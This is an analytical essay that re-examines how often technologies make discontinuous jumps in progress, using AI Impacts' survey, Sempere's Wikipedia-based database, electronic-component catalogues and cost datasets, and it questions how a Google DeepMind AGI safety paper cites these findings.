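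Researchers who collected trends for other reasons have reached a very different conclusion. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) cites studies in which the performance of every *technology domain* improves exponentially over the long term. A technology domain is a group of artifacts that serve one function using one recognisable body of knowledge. The paper concludes that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable jumps in performance. The true rate may still be above zero, because a curve that fits well over a century can hide an advance that came ten or twenty years early, and data on a domain that contains only ships will not show the arrival of aeroplanes. But it would be odd to quote 32% as the historical rate without mentioning that other research on technological progress reports no reliable cases.

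### The mix of metrics

Selection also affected which kinds of metric entered the survey. Product features had about 4.6 jumps per trend, while the other metrics had about 0.7. If w is the share of product features in some other population, and each kind of metric jumps as often there as it did in the survey, then:

jumps per trend = w × 4.6 + (1 − w) × 0.7

| Product features in the population | Jumps per trend | Trends with at least one jump |
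|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 | 81% |
| 42% (as in the survey) | 2.3 | 53% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 44% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 37% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 32% |

If product features were only 10% of the population of trends, the average number of jumps per trend would fall by more than half, while the share of trends with a jump would fall by less than a third. The average would fall more because product features tended to have several jumps each.

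The 53% upper bound also doesn't apply to product features alone, since the figure for that group is 81% (top row). Selection has inflated the 81% too, but a correction for product features should still start from it.

Nobody knows the right value of w, and it can't be determined from the survey. Grace gives two possible explanations for why so many of the metrics are product features. The team may have succeeded in focusing on the kind of trend that jumps, or product features may be easier to measure, which would make people more likely both to study them and to find jumps in them.

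Changing the mix of metrics does not correct for selection within each kind, so an estimate needs both corrections. The correction for r should come first, separately for each kind. At r = 5, the share of trends with a jump falls from 81% to 46% for product features and from 32% to 9% for the others. If product features are then 10% of the population, about 12% of all trends had a jump, compared with 53% in the survey. Neither the value of r nor the 10% share is an extreme assumption.

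### How the survey became evidence that jumps are rare

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites two pages by AI Impacts in support of a low rate of jumps. It cites the main survey page for the historical search and dates it to 2021, presumably because AI Impacts last updated that page in March 2021. It cites "Grace (2020)" for the conclusion that the rate is relatively low. According to the reference list, this is the discussion of AGI that AI Impacts first published in February 2018, not Grace's April 2020 announcement of the completed results.

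This matters because that page still relies on the five or so jumps that AI Impacts had verified before it finished searching. AI Impacts last updated the page on 26 May 2020, six weeks after Grace announced the full results, but left the old count in place. A footnote in the version on AI Impacts' main website lists the documented jumps as nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. In the completed survey, only the first two produced large robust jumps. The land speed record has no jump when measured against one straight line through all the records, and the one jump in aircraft speed was 19 years.

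Google DeepMind combines the search behind the finished survey with a conclusion that AI Impacts drew before it finished the survey. The conclusion may still be correct, and Google DeepMind's "relatively low" is milder than the "extremely low" on the page it cites. But Google DeepMind's wording suggests that the conclusion followed from the extensive search, an inference that Grace had come to trust less.

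The completed survey can't establish by itself that jumps are rare either. Its upper bound of 32% counts against the claim that most technologies go through a large, clear jump, but it is equally compatible with a rate of 1% and a rate of 30%. Even if the researchers missed nothing, concluding that fewer than one trend in ten contains such a jump requires assuming that r is at least 4.2. For fewer than one in twenty, r has to be at least 8.8, and for fewer than one in a hundred, about 46. Anyone who cites the survey as evidence that jumps are rare is therefore assuming something about how well people can spot jumps in advance, usually without saying so.

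Google DeepMind's narrower claim, about fields where many people work hard on the same measure, fits the survey better. Google DeepMind argues that researchers in such a field split the work into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one often leaves the others as bottlenecks. The most relevant trends are those closest to what people wanted from a technology. AI Impacts studied six metrics that roughly captured a product's purpose and three that roughly captured its overall value, and none of the nine had a large jump.

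That is better evidence for Google DeepMind than the survey's overall rates, though nine trends is a small sample. Even if 28% of such trends had large jumps, a random sample of nine would contain none about one time in twenty. If the selection favoured trends with jumps, finding none would be stronger evidence that jumps are rare, but Grace notes that the three measures of value were particularly hard to track, so the researchers may have missed some. She also leaves open whether jumps become less likely when people put more effort into a metric. Shipping companies competed for decades over the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the record still jumped once aeroplanes could make the trip.

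A low historical rate also supports other steps in these arguments. AI Impacts uses it to answer the suggestion that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm. It argues that society has invented many simple things before, and since jumps are rare, simple inventions can't produce them very often. Google DeepMind argues similarly about threshold effects, in which a small improvement suddenly makes new abilities possible. Such thresholds exist in other fields where jumps are rare, so it expects them to have little effect in AI. Both arguments would be much weaker if 20% of trends had large robust jumps than if 1% did. Google DeepMind's evidence that scores on broad AI benchmarks rise fairly predictably with computation does not depend on the historical rate.

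## Splitting and merging related metrics

The estimated rate of jumps depends heavily on how many trends researchers count for each technology. They would still have to decide this even if they could examine every technology without favouring the abrupt ones.

### One technology, many metrics

The eight metrics that AI Impacts lists for cotton gins are:

- cotton that the machine can gin per minute in perfect laboratory conditions
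- cotton that users gin per day
- cotton that users gin per worker per day
- the same, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and of the workers
- the cost of producing one dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of workers injured by ginning
- how common gins are
- the value of cotton

The list of metrics could easily be longer. Anyone measuring output can use pounds or dollars, per worker or per machine, in a laboratory or on a plantation, with or without an adjustment for quality. Those four choices alone give 16 metrics. AI Impacts adds that one would also have to specify where the figures come from, such as sources its researchers could find within a day.

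One machine can affect these metrics differently. Eli Whitney's gin was probably a jump in pounds of cotton per person per day. The researchers tentatively doubt that it was a large jump in cost, though it may have been a smaller one. Grace adds that people seem to have kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years, so the prevalence of Whitney's design might have risen quite gradually. Depending on which metrics someone picks, the same gin could count as one jump in a single trend or one jump among eight trends.

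The telegraph is a cleaner example, because message length alone determines which metrics jumped. The first transatlantic cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took about nine days to cross. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The survey used a message of 140 characters, for which the cable was a very large jump. If the researchers had tracked a separate trend for every length from 100 to 3,000 words, in steps of 100, they would have had 30 trends, and the cable would have made no difference to more than half of them.

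### Counting events instead of jumps

This is why Grace prefers to count events rather than jumps when she wants an absolute number. Counting events reduces the 14 large robust jumps to 10, because the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the jumps, and the *Great Eastern* and the first non-stop transatlantic flight account for two each.

It also reduces the full set of 88 jumps to 63 events. All the repetition occurs in three groups of trends:

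| Group | Jumps | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Structure height (four trends) | 25 | 13 |
| Ship size (four trends) | 21 | 14 |
| Speed across the Atlantic (three trends) | 16 | 10 |
| All other trends | 26 | 26 |

If AI Impacts had added a fifth height record that also went back before the pyramids, the Pyramid of Djoser would have produced another jump, but there would still be ten events. A count of events also helps to estimate how often they happen anywhere in the world. Nine of the ten came after 1800, so between then and 2019 there was one at least every 24 years on average. Further research could add events and shorten that interval, though stricter judgements about the known ones could lengthen it.

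However, a count of events has no denominator, so it isn't enough to estimate how likely a particular technology is to jump. Ten events among 50 technologies would imply a far higher probability than ten among 50,000.

The number of events also depends on how researchers divide up their metrics. The second telegraph cable carried a short message across the Atlantic at an average of about 35,000 knots. The bomber that crossed in 1919 averaged 106 knots, and the first intercontinental ballistic missile could travel at about 10,000. If AI Impacts had kept a single record for the fastest crossing by anything, whether a message, a passenger or a bomb, neither the bomber nor the missile would have broken it, and the list would have eight events instead of ten.

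Counting jumps also requires deciding where one event ends and another begins. AI Impacts treats the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 as two events. Cyrus West Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable in those years, so one could also count them as a single project that took nine years to succeed. The record of book production has an entry only every 50 or 100 years, and four of its five "events" are just periods in which Europe produced more books than expected from the trend.

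### Recounting the survey

The published 32% is a share of trends. AI Impacts' own results are detailed enough to recount it by area, or with some areas merged, or with extra trends added:

| What one counts | Total | With a large robust jump | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends, as published | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| Areas | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Areas, with the three transatlantic ones merged | 19 | 7 | 37% |
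| Trends, plus ten near-copies of a smooth one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Trends, plus ten near-copies of one that jumped | 48 | 22 | 46% |

The share rises from 32% to 43% partly because an area counts in full if any of its trends jumps. Explosives count, for example, although AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost. The share also rises because six of the nine areas with a large robust jump contain only one trend, and those trends carry more weight when every area counts equally.

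We can separate the two effects by giving each area credit only for the share of its trends that jumped. Structure height then scores 3/4, ship size and explosives score 1/2 each, and the six single-trend areas score 1 each. The total is 7.75 out of 21, or 37%. So equal weighting explains about half of the increase, and giving full credit for a single jump explains the rest.

Merging areas can raise or lower the share that had a large robust jump. The three transatlantic areas (passengers, messages and military payloads) all had one, so treating them as a single area lowers the share from 43% to 37%. One could just as reasonably merge image recognition and chess into a single area for AI. Neither had a large robust jump, so that would raise the share to 9 of 20, or 45%.

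The last two rows of the table show the effect of splitting metrics more finely. The ten near-copies of a smooth trend could be the ratings of chess programs under ten different time limits. The ten near-copies of a trend that jumped could be explosive power per gram, per litre, per crate and so on. Someone could reach the share they wanted without adding many near-copies. Adding 14 of the explosives trend would raise the share to 50%, and adding 82 of the chess trend would lower it to 10%.

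The survey already contains some nearly identical metrics. According to AI Impacts, the records for the tallest structure ever built and the tallest freestanding structure ever built differ only between 1954 and 2008, when the tallest structures on land were masts held up by guy ropes. Each record spans about 12,000 years and has six jumps, five of which are the same in both.

The records for carrying passengers and military payloads across the Atlantic also coincided until the missile of 1957, which shows that trends that were similar in the past can later diverge. Separate records are useful here because a missile can't carry passengers, so a record for passengers alone would not show its effect.

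AI Impacts could have split bridges into several trends. It plotted records for five types of bridge but entered bridge spans in its summary data as one trend. Replacing that trend with the five types would have given 42 trends, and the rate would have been between 26% and 38%, depending on how many of the five had a large robust jump.

### What AI Impacts left out

AI Impacts limited this problem by leaving out three kinds of metric. It expected each kind to contain many jumps that were not worth investigating individually, so excluding these metrics lowers the estimated rate of jumps. Whether the lower rate is more accurate depends on the kind of metric.

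Contrived metrics are the easiest to dismiss. AI Impacts gives the example of average weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one grocery shop, during the period when her household discovered that the shop had the cheapest seltzer. A smooth metric, such as seltzer deliveries to the whole country, is just as easy to contrive. The share of contrived metrics with a jump would therefore depend only on what their inventors wanted to show.

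AI Impacts also left out metrics very far from anyone's concern. Without this rule, the survey would have mixed the results of technological effort with quantities that nobody was trying to improve. AI Impacts had similarly limited its earlier claim that jumps are rare to "natural and desirable metrics". The restriction also makes sense for readers who want to apply the rate to a technology under active development.

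The rule is hard to apply consistently, though, because people care about some metrics more than others. The altitude record met the rule's standard, but Grace suspects that changing demand for things only loosely connected with altitude may have driven it more than technology did. The Paris Gun fired its shells 25 miles up to frighten a distant city, and she thinks such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If altitude is excluded as too far from anyone's purpose, the rate falls to 11 of 37, or 30%, with nine events.

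The remaining rule excludes metrics very close to ones that AI Impacts already knew had jumped. For example, it excludes explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb, which would jump whenever explosive power per gram did. The rule prevents anyone from counting nuclear weapons many times, but AI Impacts states no matching rule against near-copies of smooth metrics, so applying this exclusion strictly would push the estimated rate of jumps too low.

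We can estimate the size of this effect from the survey's own trends. If we keep only one of the three height records that Djoser broke and one of the two ship-size trends in which the *Great Eastern* jumped, 9 of the remaining 35 trends have a large robust jump, or 26%. If we also keep only one smooth trend each for particle accelerators, telecommunications and Royal Navy warships, the rate rises again to 9 of 30, or 30%. A rule against near-copies should apply to both smooth trends and trends with jumps, preferably before anyone knows which trends have jumped.

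### Broad and narrow categories

Near-copies make one technology count many times. The opposite problem arises when a single entry covers many technologies. If a field contains n separate trends, each with probability q of having a jump, and the trends are independent of one another, then:

chance of at least one jump in the field = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each trend has a 5% chance of a jump, a field of ten independent trends has a 40% chance of at least one jump (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a field of 50 has a 92% chance. Trends in one field are usually related, which lowers the chance. In the extreme case where all ten trends always jump together, the field has a 5% chance, the same as a single trend.

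The formula can also convert a rate for fields into a rate for trends. If 24% of fields have a jump in at least one trend, and each field contains ten independent trends, then each trend has a 2.7% chance of a jump. Both percentages describe the same history, so anyone quoting one has to say whether it refers to fields or to the trends within them.

Splitting and merging metrics matters for the estimate that 12 of 50 technologies (24%) had a "big" jump. The data come from Nuño Sempere's *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (2020), which counts robotics and condoms as one technology each. Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps were large and robust, and an AI Impacts researcher checked this guess using the eight cases that the two projects had in common. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven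 (43%), so a third might be slightly too low.

But the researcher also argued that broad categories could be inflating the rate. Even if jumps are very rare in individual technologies, most broad categories may contain at least one. The rate for a typical technology would then be well below the rate for Sempere's categories. The researcher thought that AI might be best understood as a broad category, in which case the higher rate could be about right for it. We still wouldn't know which part of AI had jumped, and the researcher thought a jump in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

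Sempere called this an interesting hypothesis but pointed out that breadth has other effects. Broad fields may attract more talent and money. They may also be harder to improve by a given percentage, because a large advance in one part of a field is a much smaller advance for the field as a whole. He then divided his 50 technologies into 21 broad and 29 narrower ones and compared them:

| Size of jump | Broad categories | Narrower categories |
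|---|---|---|
| Big | 24% (5) | 24% (7) |
| Medium | 29% (6) | 10% (3) |
| Small | 14% (3) | 28% (8) |
| None | 33% (7) | 38% (11) |

The share with a big jump is the same in both groups, which counts against the hypothesis. The share with a medium jump is nearly three times as high in the broad group, which fits the hypothesis, but there are only nine medium jumps. If breadth made no difference, at least six of the nine would still fall in the broad group about one time in ten by chance.

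The equal shares of big jumps are also too sensitive to a few debatable classifications to show whether breadth matters. Sempere classified fields by whether they had more than one broad subcategory, together with his own intuition. He put rockets in the narrower group, although he notes in his database that the Wikipedia category includes both fire arrows and space rockets. Spaceflight is also in the narrower group, and both had big jumps, so moving these two to the broad group would change the shares to 30% for broad categories and 19% for narrower ones. Moving aluminium from the broad group to the narrower one instead would give 20% for broad categories and 27% for narrower ones.

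Sempere's figures also aren't a direct test of the formula. The formula counts a field as having jumped if any part of it did, but Sempere judged the size of the jump for the category as a whole. For example, he rated the jump for glass in general as medium, citing the cheapness and speed that came with the industrial revolution. According to a passage he copied into his database, an automatic machine of 1905 cut the cost of making a gross of bottles from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. He might well have given a higher rating to a category for glass bottles alone.

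### Taking the best value or the average

A jump in one metric affects a combined metric differently depending on how researchers combine them. A record takes the best value from any source, so combining two technologies in one record can create a jump that neither had on its own.

For example, an old kind of aircraft might have reached an altitude of 100 units and be improving by one unit a year, while a new kind is at 64 and doubles its altitude every year. Next year the old kind will be at 101 and the new one at 128. The combined record will rise from 100 to 128, which is 28 years of progress at the old rate in one year, or a jump of 27 years, even though both kinds of aircraft will be exactly on their own trends.

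The size of this jump also depends on how often measurements are taken. With monthly measurements, the new aircraft would pass the old one in a series of small steps, the first worth about one year of progress and the second about six. These steps would look more like a change in the rate of progress than a jump.

Grace describes something similar in the real altitude record, where rockets improved faster than other objects and eventually overtook them. The record rose abruptly in 1957, when somebody launched small pellets that reached an altitude of 864,000 km in a day. AI Impacts measured this as a 35-year jump relative to the record for all objects. Grace thinks the pellets would have been less surprising to anyone extrapolating from liquid-fuelled rockets alone.

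A minimum requirement for entering the record, such as the range that aeroplanes needed to cross the Atlantic, can make the jump much larger. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, Grace calculates that it needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. The previous record for a military payload was 288 knots. Any missile that qualified would therefore beat the record by a wide margin, however gradually rockets had been improving. She adds that someone following the trend in rocket speed could plausibly have predicted the jump.

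Taking the best value can also hide jumps, because an advance that stays below the overall record doesn't appear in it. In a hypothetical record for crossing the Atlantic by any means, the telegraph would have hidden the jumps made by the aeroplane and the missile.

Averaging usually makes jumps smaller. If ten trends grow at the same percentage rate and one gains 100 years of progress at once, their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, gains only ten years, which is barely a jump. Only a jump on the scale of nuclear weapons would still stand out clearly, since 7,000 years of progress in one trend would be 700 years in the mean.

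Grace had expected broad trends to be smoother for roughly this reason. She thought the top speed of a Volkswagen would be jumpier than the top speed of cars, which would be jumpier than the top speed of transport in general. But top speeds are records rather than averages, and she recognised that a fast-improving narrow trend can cause an abrupt change when it overtakes a broader one. She left open whether broader trends are smoother. A survey that mixes records with averages, such as national death rates, can't be used to answer this without separating the two.

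### How much information related trends add

Counting related trends separately can also make a rate look more precise than it is. If AI Impacts had entered each of its 38 trends ten times, the share with a large robust jump would still be 32%. But treating the 380 entries as independent would narrow the 95% interval from 19% to 47% down to 27% to 36%, even though the copies add no information.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each household. Members of a household tend to resemble one another, so four people from one home reveal less about a city than four people from different homes. The *design effect* measures how much this matters:

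design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective number of trends = actual number of trends ÷ design effect

For technology trends, m is the number of trends per area. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike trends in the same area are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than trends from different areas, and 1 if, in each area, either every trend has a jump or none does.

AI Impacts studied twelve areas with one trend each, four with two, two with three and three with four. When areas differ in size, m should be the average size of the area to which a randomly chosen trend belongs. Twelve trends have an area to themselves, eight are in areas of two, six are in areas of three and twelve are in areas of four:

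m = (12 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 12 × 4) ÷ 38 = 2.47

A standard estimate of ρ from the pattern of large robust jumps in the survey is about 0.4. This gives:

design effect = 1 + (2.47 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.59
effective number of trends = 38 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 24

The 38 trends therefore provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval around the 32% widens to 17–52%. If the three transatlantic areas are counted as one, ρ rises to nearly 0.5 and the effective number of trends falls to about 21. These figures are rough because only nine of the 21 areas contain more than one trend, and only those nine provide evidence of how much trends in the same area agree.

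Adjusting for the design effect widens the interval around the estimated rate of jumps but doesn't change the estimate. If researchers happened to add more near-copies of metrics in areas that jumped, the estimate would still be too high, and they would have to give those areas less weight to correct it.

Jumps in different areas may also be connected. The *Great Eastern* was too large to succeed as a passenger ship, and its owners ended up using it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Both the ship and the cable are among the ten events. Grace finds it implausible that one jump caused the other, but suggests that the time and place may have been unusually good for individual dreamers to carry out ambitious projects. If such periods exist, trends in different areas are not fully independent either, and the effective number of trends is lower still.

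## Drawing cases from a list made for another purpose

Researchers can avoid hand-picking suspected jumps by taking a list compiled for another purpose and judging every entry on it. The list then serves as the sampling frame. But even if its makers never thought about jumps, the list can still contain too many or too few of them if technologies were included for reasons related to how abruptly they improved.

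### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped and how large the jump was. He collected no performance data. He thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not.

| What one counts | Technologies | Share of 50 | 95% interval |
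|---|---|---|---|
| A jump or possible jump of any size | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| A jump of any size, without the possible ones | 19 | 38% | 26–52% |
| A "big" jump | 12 | 24% | 14–37% |
| A jump that AI Impacts would call large and robust | 4 (a guess) | 8% | 3–19% |

The last row uses Sempere's guess of one third, and its interval leaves out the uncertainty in that guess. He suspected that 8% was too low, because AI Impacts' test excludes printing, which he considered a big jump. On the other hand, one of the 12 big jumps, in transistors, is listed only as a "maybe" in his database.

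The 50 entries include aviation, glass, condoms, roller coasters and the portable gas stove, but no drug or crop. They also include perpetual motion machines, which could not have jumped because none has ever worked. Some entries overlap. Rockets and spaceflight both count as big jumps, and the automobile, the diesel car and the internal combustion engine are listed separately.

Sempere thought the list was mostly random with respect to jumps, because Wikipedia's editors were probably not thinking about them. But he warned that the editors might favour technologies that come to mind easily or that matter in the English-speaking world. People are probably also more inclined to write the history of a technology if something dramatic happened in it. The inclusion ratio r would then be above 1 for Wikipedia too, though surely lower than for a survey that asked people for examples of jumps.

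His own judgement could err in either direction. He suspected that somebody interested in jumps would see too many, and suggested pooling the verdicts of several people. But he said he knew little about chromatography or bladed weapons and marked both "probably not", though he added that any of the newer types of chromatography could have been a jump. Not knowing a field probably made him miss jumps.

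He also chose what to measure after reading the history. He counted aluminium because new refining processes made it cheap, and the automobile because Ford sped up production. For rockets, he cited spinning, which improved accuracy, and then a nozzle that raised efficiency from 2% to 64%. A technology counted if it jumped on any one metric, so the share of individual trends that jumped would be below 24%.

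### How long a technology waits for a jump

Sempere also estimated a yearly rate of about 0.1%. Among the technologies with a big jump, the jump came an average of 1,055 years after the technology was first mentioned. The estimate happens to match AI Impacts' averaged rate of 0.001, but it depends on some very early starting dates in his database, such as 630 BC for aviation and 500 BC for aluminium.

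He therefore tried again, leaving out printing, which had jumped by 1450, and counting from 1750 or from each technology's first mention, whichever came later. The 11 remaining waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which gives a rate of about 1.1% a year.

That average includes only technologies that jumped. Imagine testing 50 light bulbs for a year and finding that 12 burn out, after an average of four months. It would be wrong to conclude that bulbs last four months, because the other 38 are still burning. Their hours of service belong in the calculation as well:

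yearly rate = number of first jumps ÷ years that all the technologies spent waiting for one

Sempere's database has the dates needed to add the missing years, up to 2020:

| Technologies | Number | Years of waiting since 1750 | Big jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a big jump after 1750 | 11 | 969 | 11 |
| Had no big jump | 38 | About 8,560 | 0 |
| Both groups | 49 | About 9,530 | 11 |

The rate falls from 11 ÷ 969, or 1.1% a year, to 11 ÷ 9,530, or 0.12% a year. Over a century, the first rate implies a 68% chance of a big jump and the second an 11% chance. With only 11 jumps, the 95% interval around the lower rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.21%.

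Six of the 38 technologies have no date of first mention in the database. The calculation assumes that cryptography, calendars, submarines and clocks existed before 1750, and it uses other dates in the database for artificial life (1948) and manufactured gas (1789). Leaving out all six would raise the rate only to 0.14%.

If a third of the big jumps were large and robust, the rate for those would be about 0.04% a year. Sempere's own figure is about 0.1%, which he got by multiplying a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump by a 1% yearly chance for those that do. This works for a technology near its start. As the years pass, most of the technologies that were going to jump have already jumped, so the yearly chance for the rest falls. Averaged over the roughly two centuries for which he could have observed a typical entry, the yearly chance is well under 0.1%.

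After 1800, AI Impacts' trends had large robust jumps at a rate of at least 0.13% a year, about three times the 0.04% from Wikipedia's list. One would expect the rate from Wikipedia's list to be higher, because it lists technologies, and each technology contains many trends that could jump. Part of the difference arises because the count from Wikipedia's list includes only first jumps, and part could come from the guess of one third. The rest is what one would expect if choosing trends that were suspected of jumping inflated AI Impacts' rate.

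### What the two surveys have in common

Sempere's guess of a third is consistent with the overlap with AI Impacts' survey, where three of seven big jumps were large and robust. But with only seven cases, the 95% interval for that proportion runs from 16% to 75%. If that range applied to all 12 big jumps, between 4% and 18% of the 50 technologies would have large robust jumps.

The overlap may be more useful as a rough measure of r. AI Impacts had looked into 7 of the 12 technologies that Sempere rated as big jumps (58%), but only 1 of the other 38 (3%). A technology with a big jump was thus about 22 times as likely to attract AI Impacts' attention:

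r = (7 ÷ 12) ÷ (1 ÷ 38) ≈ 22

Because the denominator is based on a single technology, the 95% interval for r is very wide, from about 3 to 160. If r were the same for large robust jumps, AI Impacts' 32% would fall to about 2% at r = 22 and to 13% at r = 3. Sempere's 8% lies between these two figures.

This estimate of r is probably too high, because Sempere knew AI Impacts' work and may have rated a jump as big partly because AI Impacts had studied it. Having someone who has never seen the survey rate the same 50 technologies would largely remove this problem. Still, even the bottom of the interval is hard to reconcile with Grace's impression that the search for jumps was ineffective.

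### Electronic components in two sales catalogues

A commercial catalogue offers far more cases than Wikipedia and includes numerical data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) combines the historical catalogues of two electronic component distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, into about 1.74 million product records. The distributors listed these parts to sell them, a reason that has little to do with the pace of progress.

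The unit of study is a *capability*, one numerical property of one kind of component, such as the clock frequency of memory chips. For each year with at least 40 usable records, the researchers took the value that only the best 1% of new products reached. The *frontier* is the best such value so far. They counted an *advance* whenever the frontier had improved by more than a factor of 1.26 since the previous year with enough records.

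They found 270 advances in 2,449 capability-years, or 11% a year. The 204 capabilities behind this figure had come through a series of filters:

| Stage | Capabilities left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 907 |
| Enough product records | 661 |
| Total change of at least a factor of 1.41 | 556 |
| Kept after a review of what each property meant | 206 |
| Kept after the removal of two faulty ones | 204 |

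The filter for total change selects on the outcome. M'Hamdi and Jeong dropped 105 candidate properties that had enough data but hardly changed in twenty years. This was reasonable for their study of how progress is distributed over time, since those properties had little progress to analyze. But an estimate of how often capabilities advance needs to include them, because leaving them out raises the estimated rate.

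The size of the correction can be estimated. The review of meanings kept 206 of 556 candidates, or 37%. If it had kept the same share of the 105, about 39 would have survived. At 12 years each, the average for the others, they would add around 470 capability-years. With no advances in those years:

270 ÷ (2,449 + 470) ≈ 9% a year

Restoring all 105, as if every one had passed the review, would give a rate of about 7%. The rate could also stay closer to 11%, because an advance requires a smaller change (a factor of 1.26) than the filter did (a factor of 1.41), so a dropped capability could still contain one advance. If all 39 had one, the rate would be 10.6%.

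The rule about data may also matter. Of the candidates with enough records, 84% passed the test for total change, compared with 67% of those with too few. Thin records may hide some of the change. But manufacturers and distributors may instead keep better records of the properties that are improving, in which case any survey limited to good data would be biased towards change.

#### Why 11% is not a rate of jumps

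The 11% and AI Impacts' yearly rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that electronics jumps a hundred times as often as other technologies. An advance is an improvement by a fixed ratio, while a jump is measured in years of past progress. A chip that improved by exactly 30% every year would have an advance every year but never a jump.

An improvement of 1.26 times in one year is more than ten years early only if the old trend was growing by less than about 2.1% a year, and a hundred years early only if it was growing by less than about 0.23% a year. Many electronic components improve faster than that. The 270 advances alone imply that the frontiers rose by at least 2.6% a year on average. At that rate, an advance that just passes the threshold is about eight years early, which AI Impacts would not count.

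Some of the advances must be much larger, so the records may well contain jumps in AI Impacts' sense. Finding them would require comparing each advance with earlier growth in the same capability. With an average of only 12 yearly observations per capability, there would often be little earlier growth to measure.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also report two figures on jumps from 29 capabilities that they selected by hand, but they say that showing punctuated progress would require a comparison with models of smooth progress. The first figure is that 78% of the runs of consecutive advances lasted a single year. Chance alone could produce this result. If every year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of runs would last one year, because the next year would usually bring no advance. The second figure is that when an advance began a three-year window, it supplied on average 79% of the improvement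 in that window. This share is high partly because each window starts with an unusually good year.

Catalogues also contain errors that can look like breakthroughs. The researchers removed two capabilities that each mixed different quantities. One mixed the current a transistor can carry with the tiny current that leaks through it, and the other mixed a voltage regulator's operating current with its standby current. If the proportion of each kind of entry changes from one year to the next, the frontier can jump without any change in the technology. The researchers say they have not validated every remaining field.

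The catalogues list only what distributors sell, so they leave out laboratory prototypes and the component's effect on the finished device. They also cover only about two decades. The 9–11% is best read as the yearly chance that the commercial frontier of a changing electronic property moves by a quarter or more.

### Datasets on cost and performance

Economists and engineers have collected technology trends for decades to forecast them. Three of these collections appear in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), and *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). None of these papers reports a count of jumps, but the trends in all three were collected for reasons unrelated to jumps.

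| Collection | Cases | How the researchers chose them | What they measured | Length of each record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 technologies | All they could find with cost and production figures for at least ten unbroken years | Cost per unit | 10 to 39 years |
| Farmer and Lafond | 66 technologies, reduced to 53 | Availability, then a test for significant improvement | Cost per unit | 8 to 79 years for the 53 |
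| Triulzi and Magee | 30 technology domains | Mostly long series from credible sources, for as many technologies as they could find | Performance, often per kilogram or per dollar | 5 to 35 data points |

Choosing technologies because data are available is more neutral than choosing them because a jump is suspected, but it produces an odd mix. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and classed 43 of them as chemicals, including some metals. Many of those 43 records stop around 1970 because they come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Farmer and Lafond removed datasets that were too similar, but aluminium, magnesium and low-density polyethylene still appear twice each. A jump rate estimated from this list would mostly describe mid-twentieth-century prices of bulk chemicals.

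#### What a record of unit costs can miss

Nagy and colleagues required that each technology keep the same functional unit throughout its record, such as a kilowatt-hour or a ton of a chemical. They also required yearly production figures. Both rules make sense for testing laws that relate cost to time and output, but they exclude one-off projects, such as the Pyramid of Djoser and the *Great Eastern*, and cases where one kind of technology replaces another measured in different units.

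Measuring only cost also leaves out some jumps. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, so a dataset of unit costs could include the atomic bomb and show no jump in 1945.

The definition of a technology domain can have a similar effect. Triulzi and Magee list a series for sending information by electricity that begins in 1858, the year of the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Mail ships belong to a different domain, so the series includes no slower, earlier means of communication against which the telegraph could count as a jump. Their series for passenger aircraft begins in 1926, seven years after an aeroplane took the transatlantic speed record from ships.

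One of AI Impacts' ten events, the superconductor of 1987, should nonetheless fall within Triulzi and Magee's data, because their series on superconducting temperature has seven data points from 1970 to 1995. They fit a single exponential curve to each domain, using only new records. The curve for superconductors rises by about 10% a year and explains 73% of the variation, compared with 78% to 99% for the other 29 domains.

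A high average growth rate can therefore hide a jump. Someone who read only the table of growth rates would think that superconductors had improved steadily, at about the same pace as solar panels.

#### Evidence from forecasting errors

Farmer and Lafond come closest to making a claim about jumps. For each of 53 technologies, they took every possible starting date in the past, used the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

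Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by the technology's average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

If costs sometimes jumped far from the trend, very large forecasting errors would be more common than under a bell-shaped distribution of shocks. The researchers found little evidence of this pattern, which statisticians call a heavy tail. They saw trends break in several technologies, but concluded that such breaks are not large and common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

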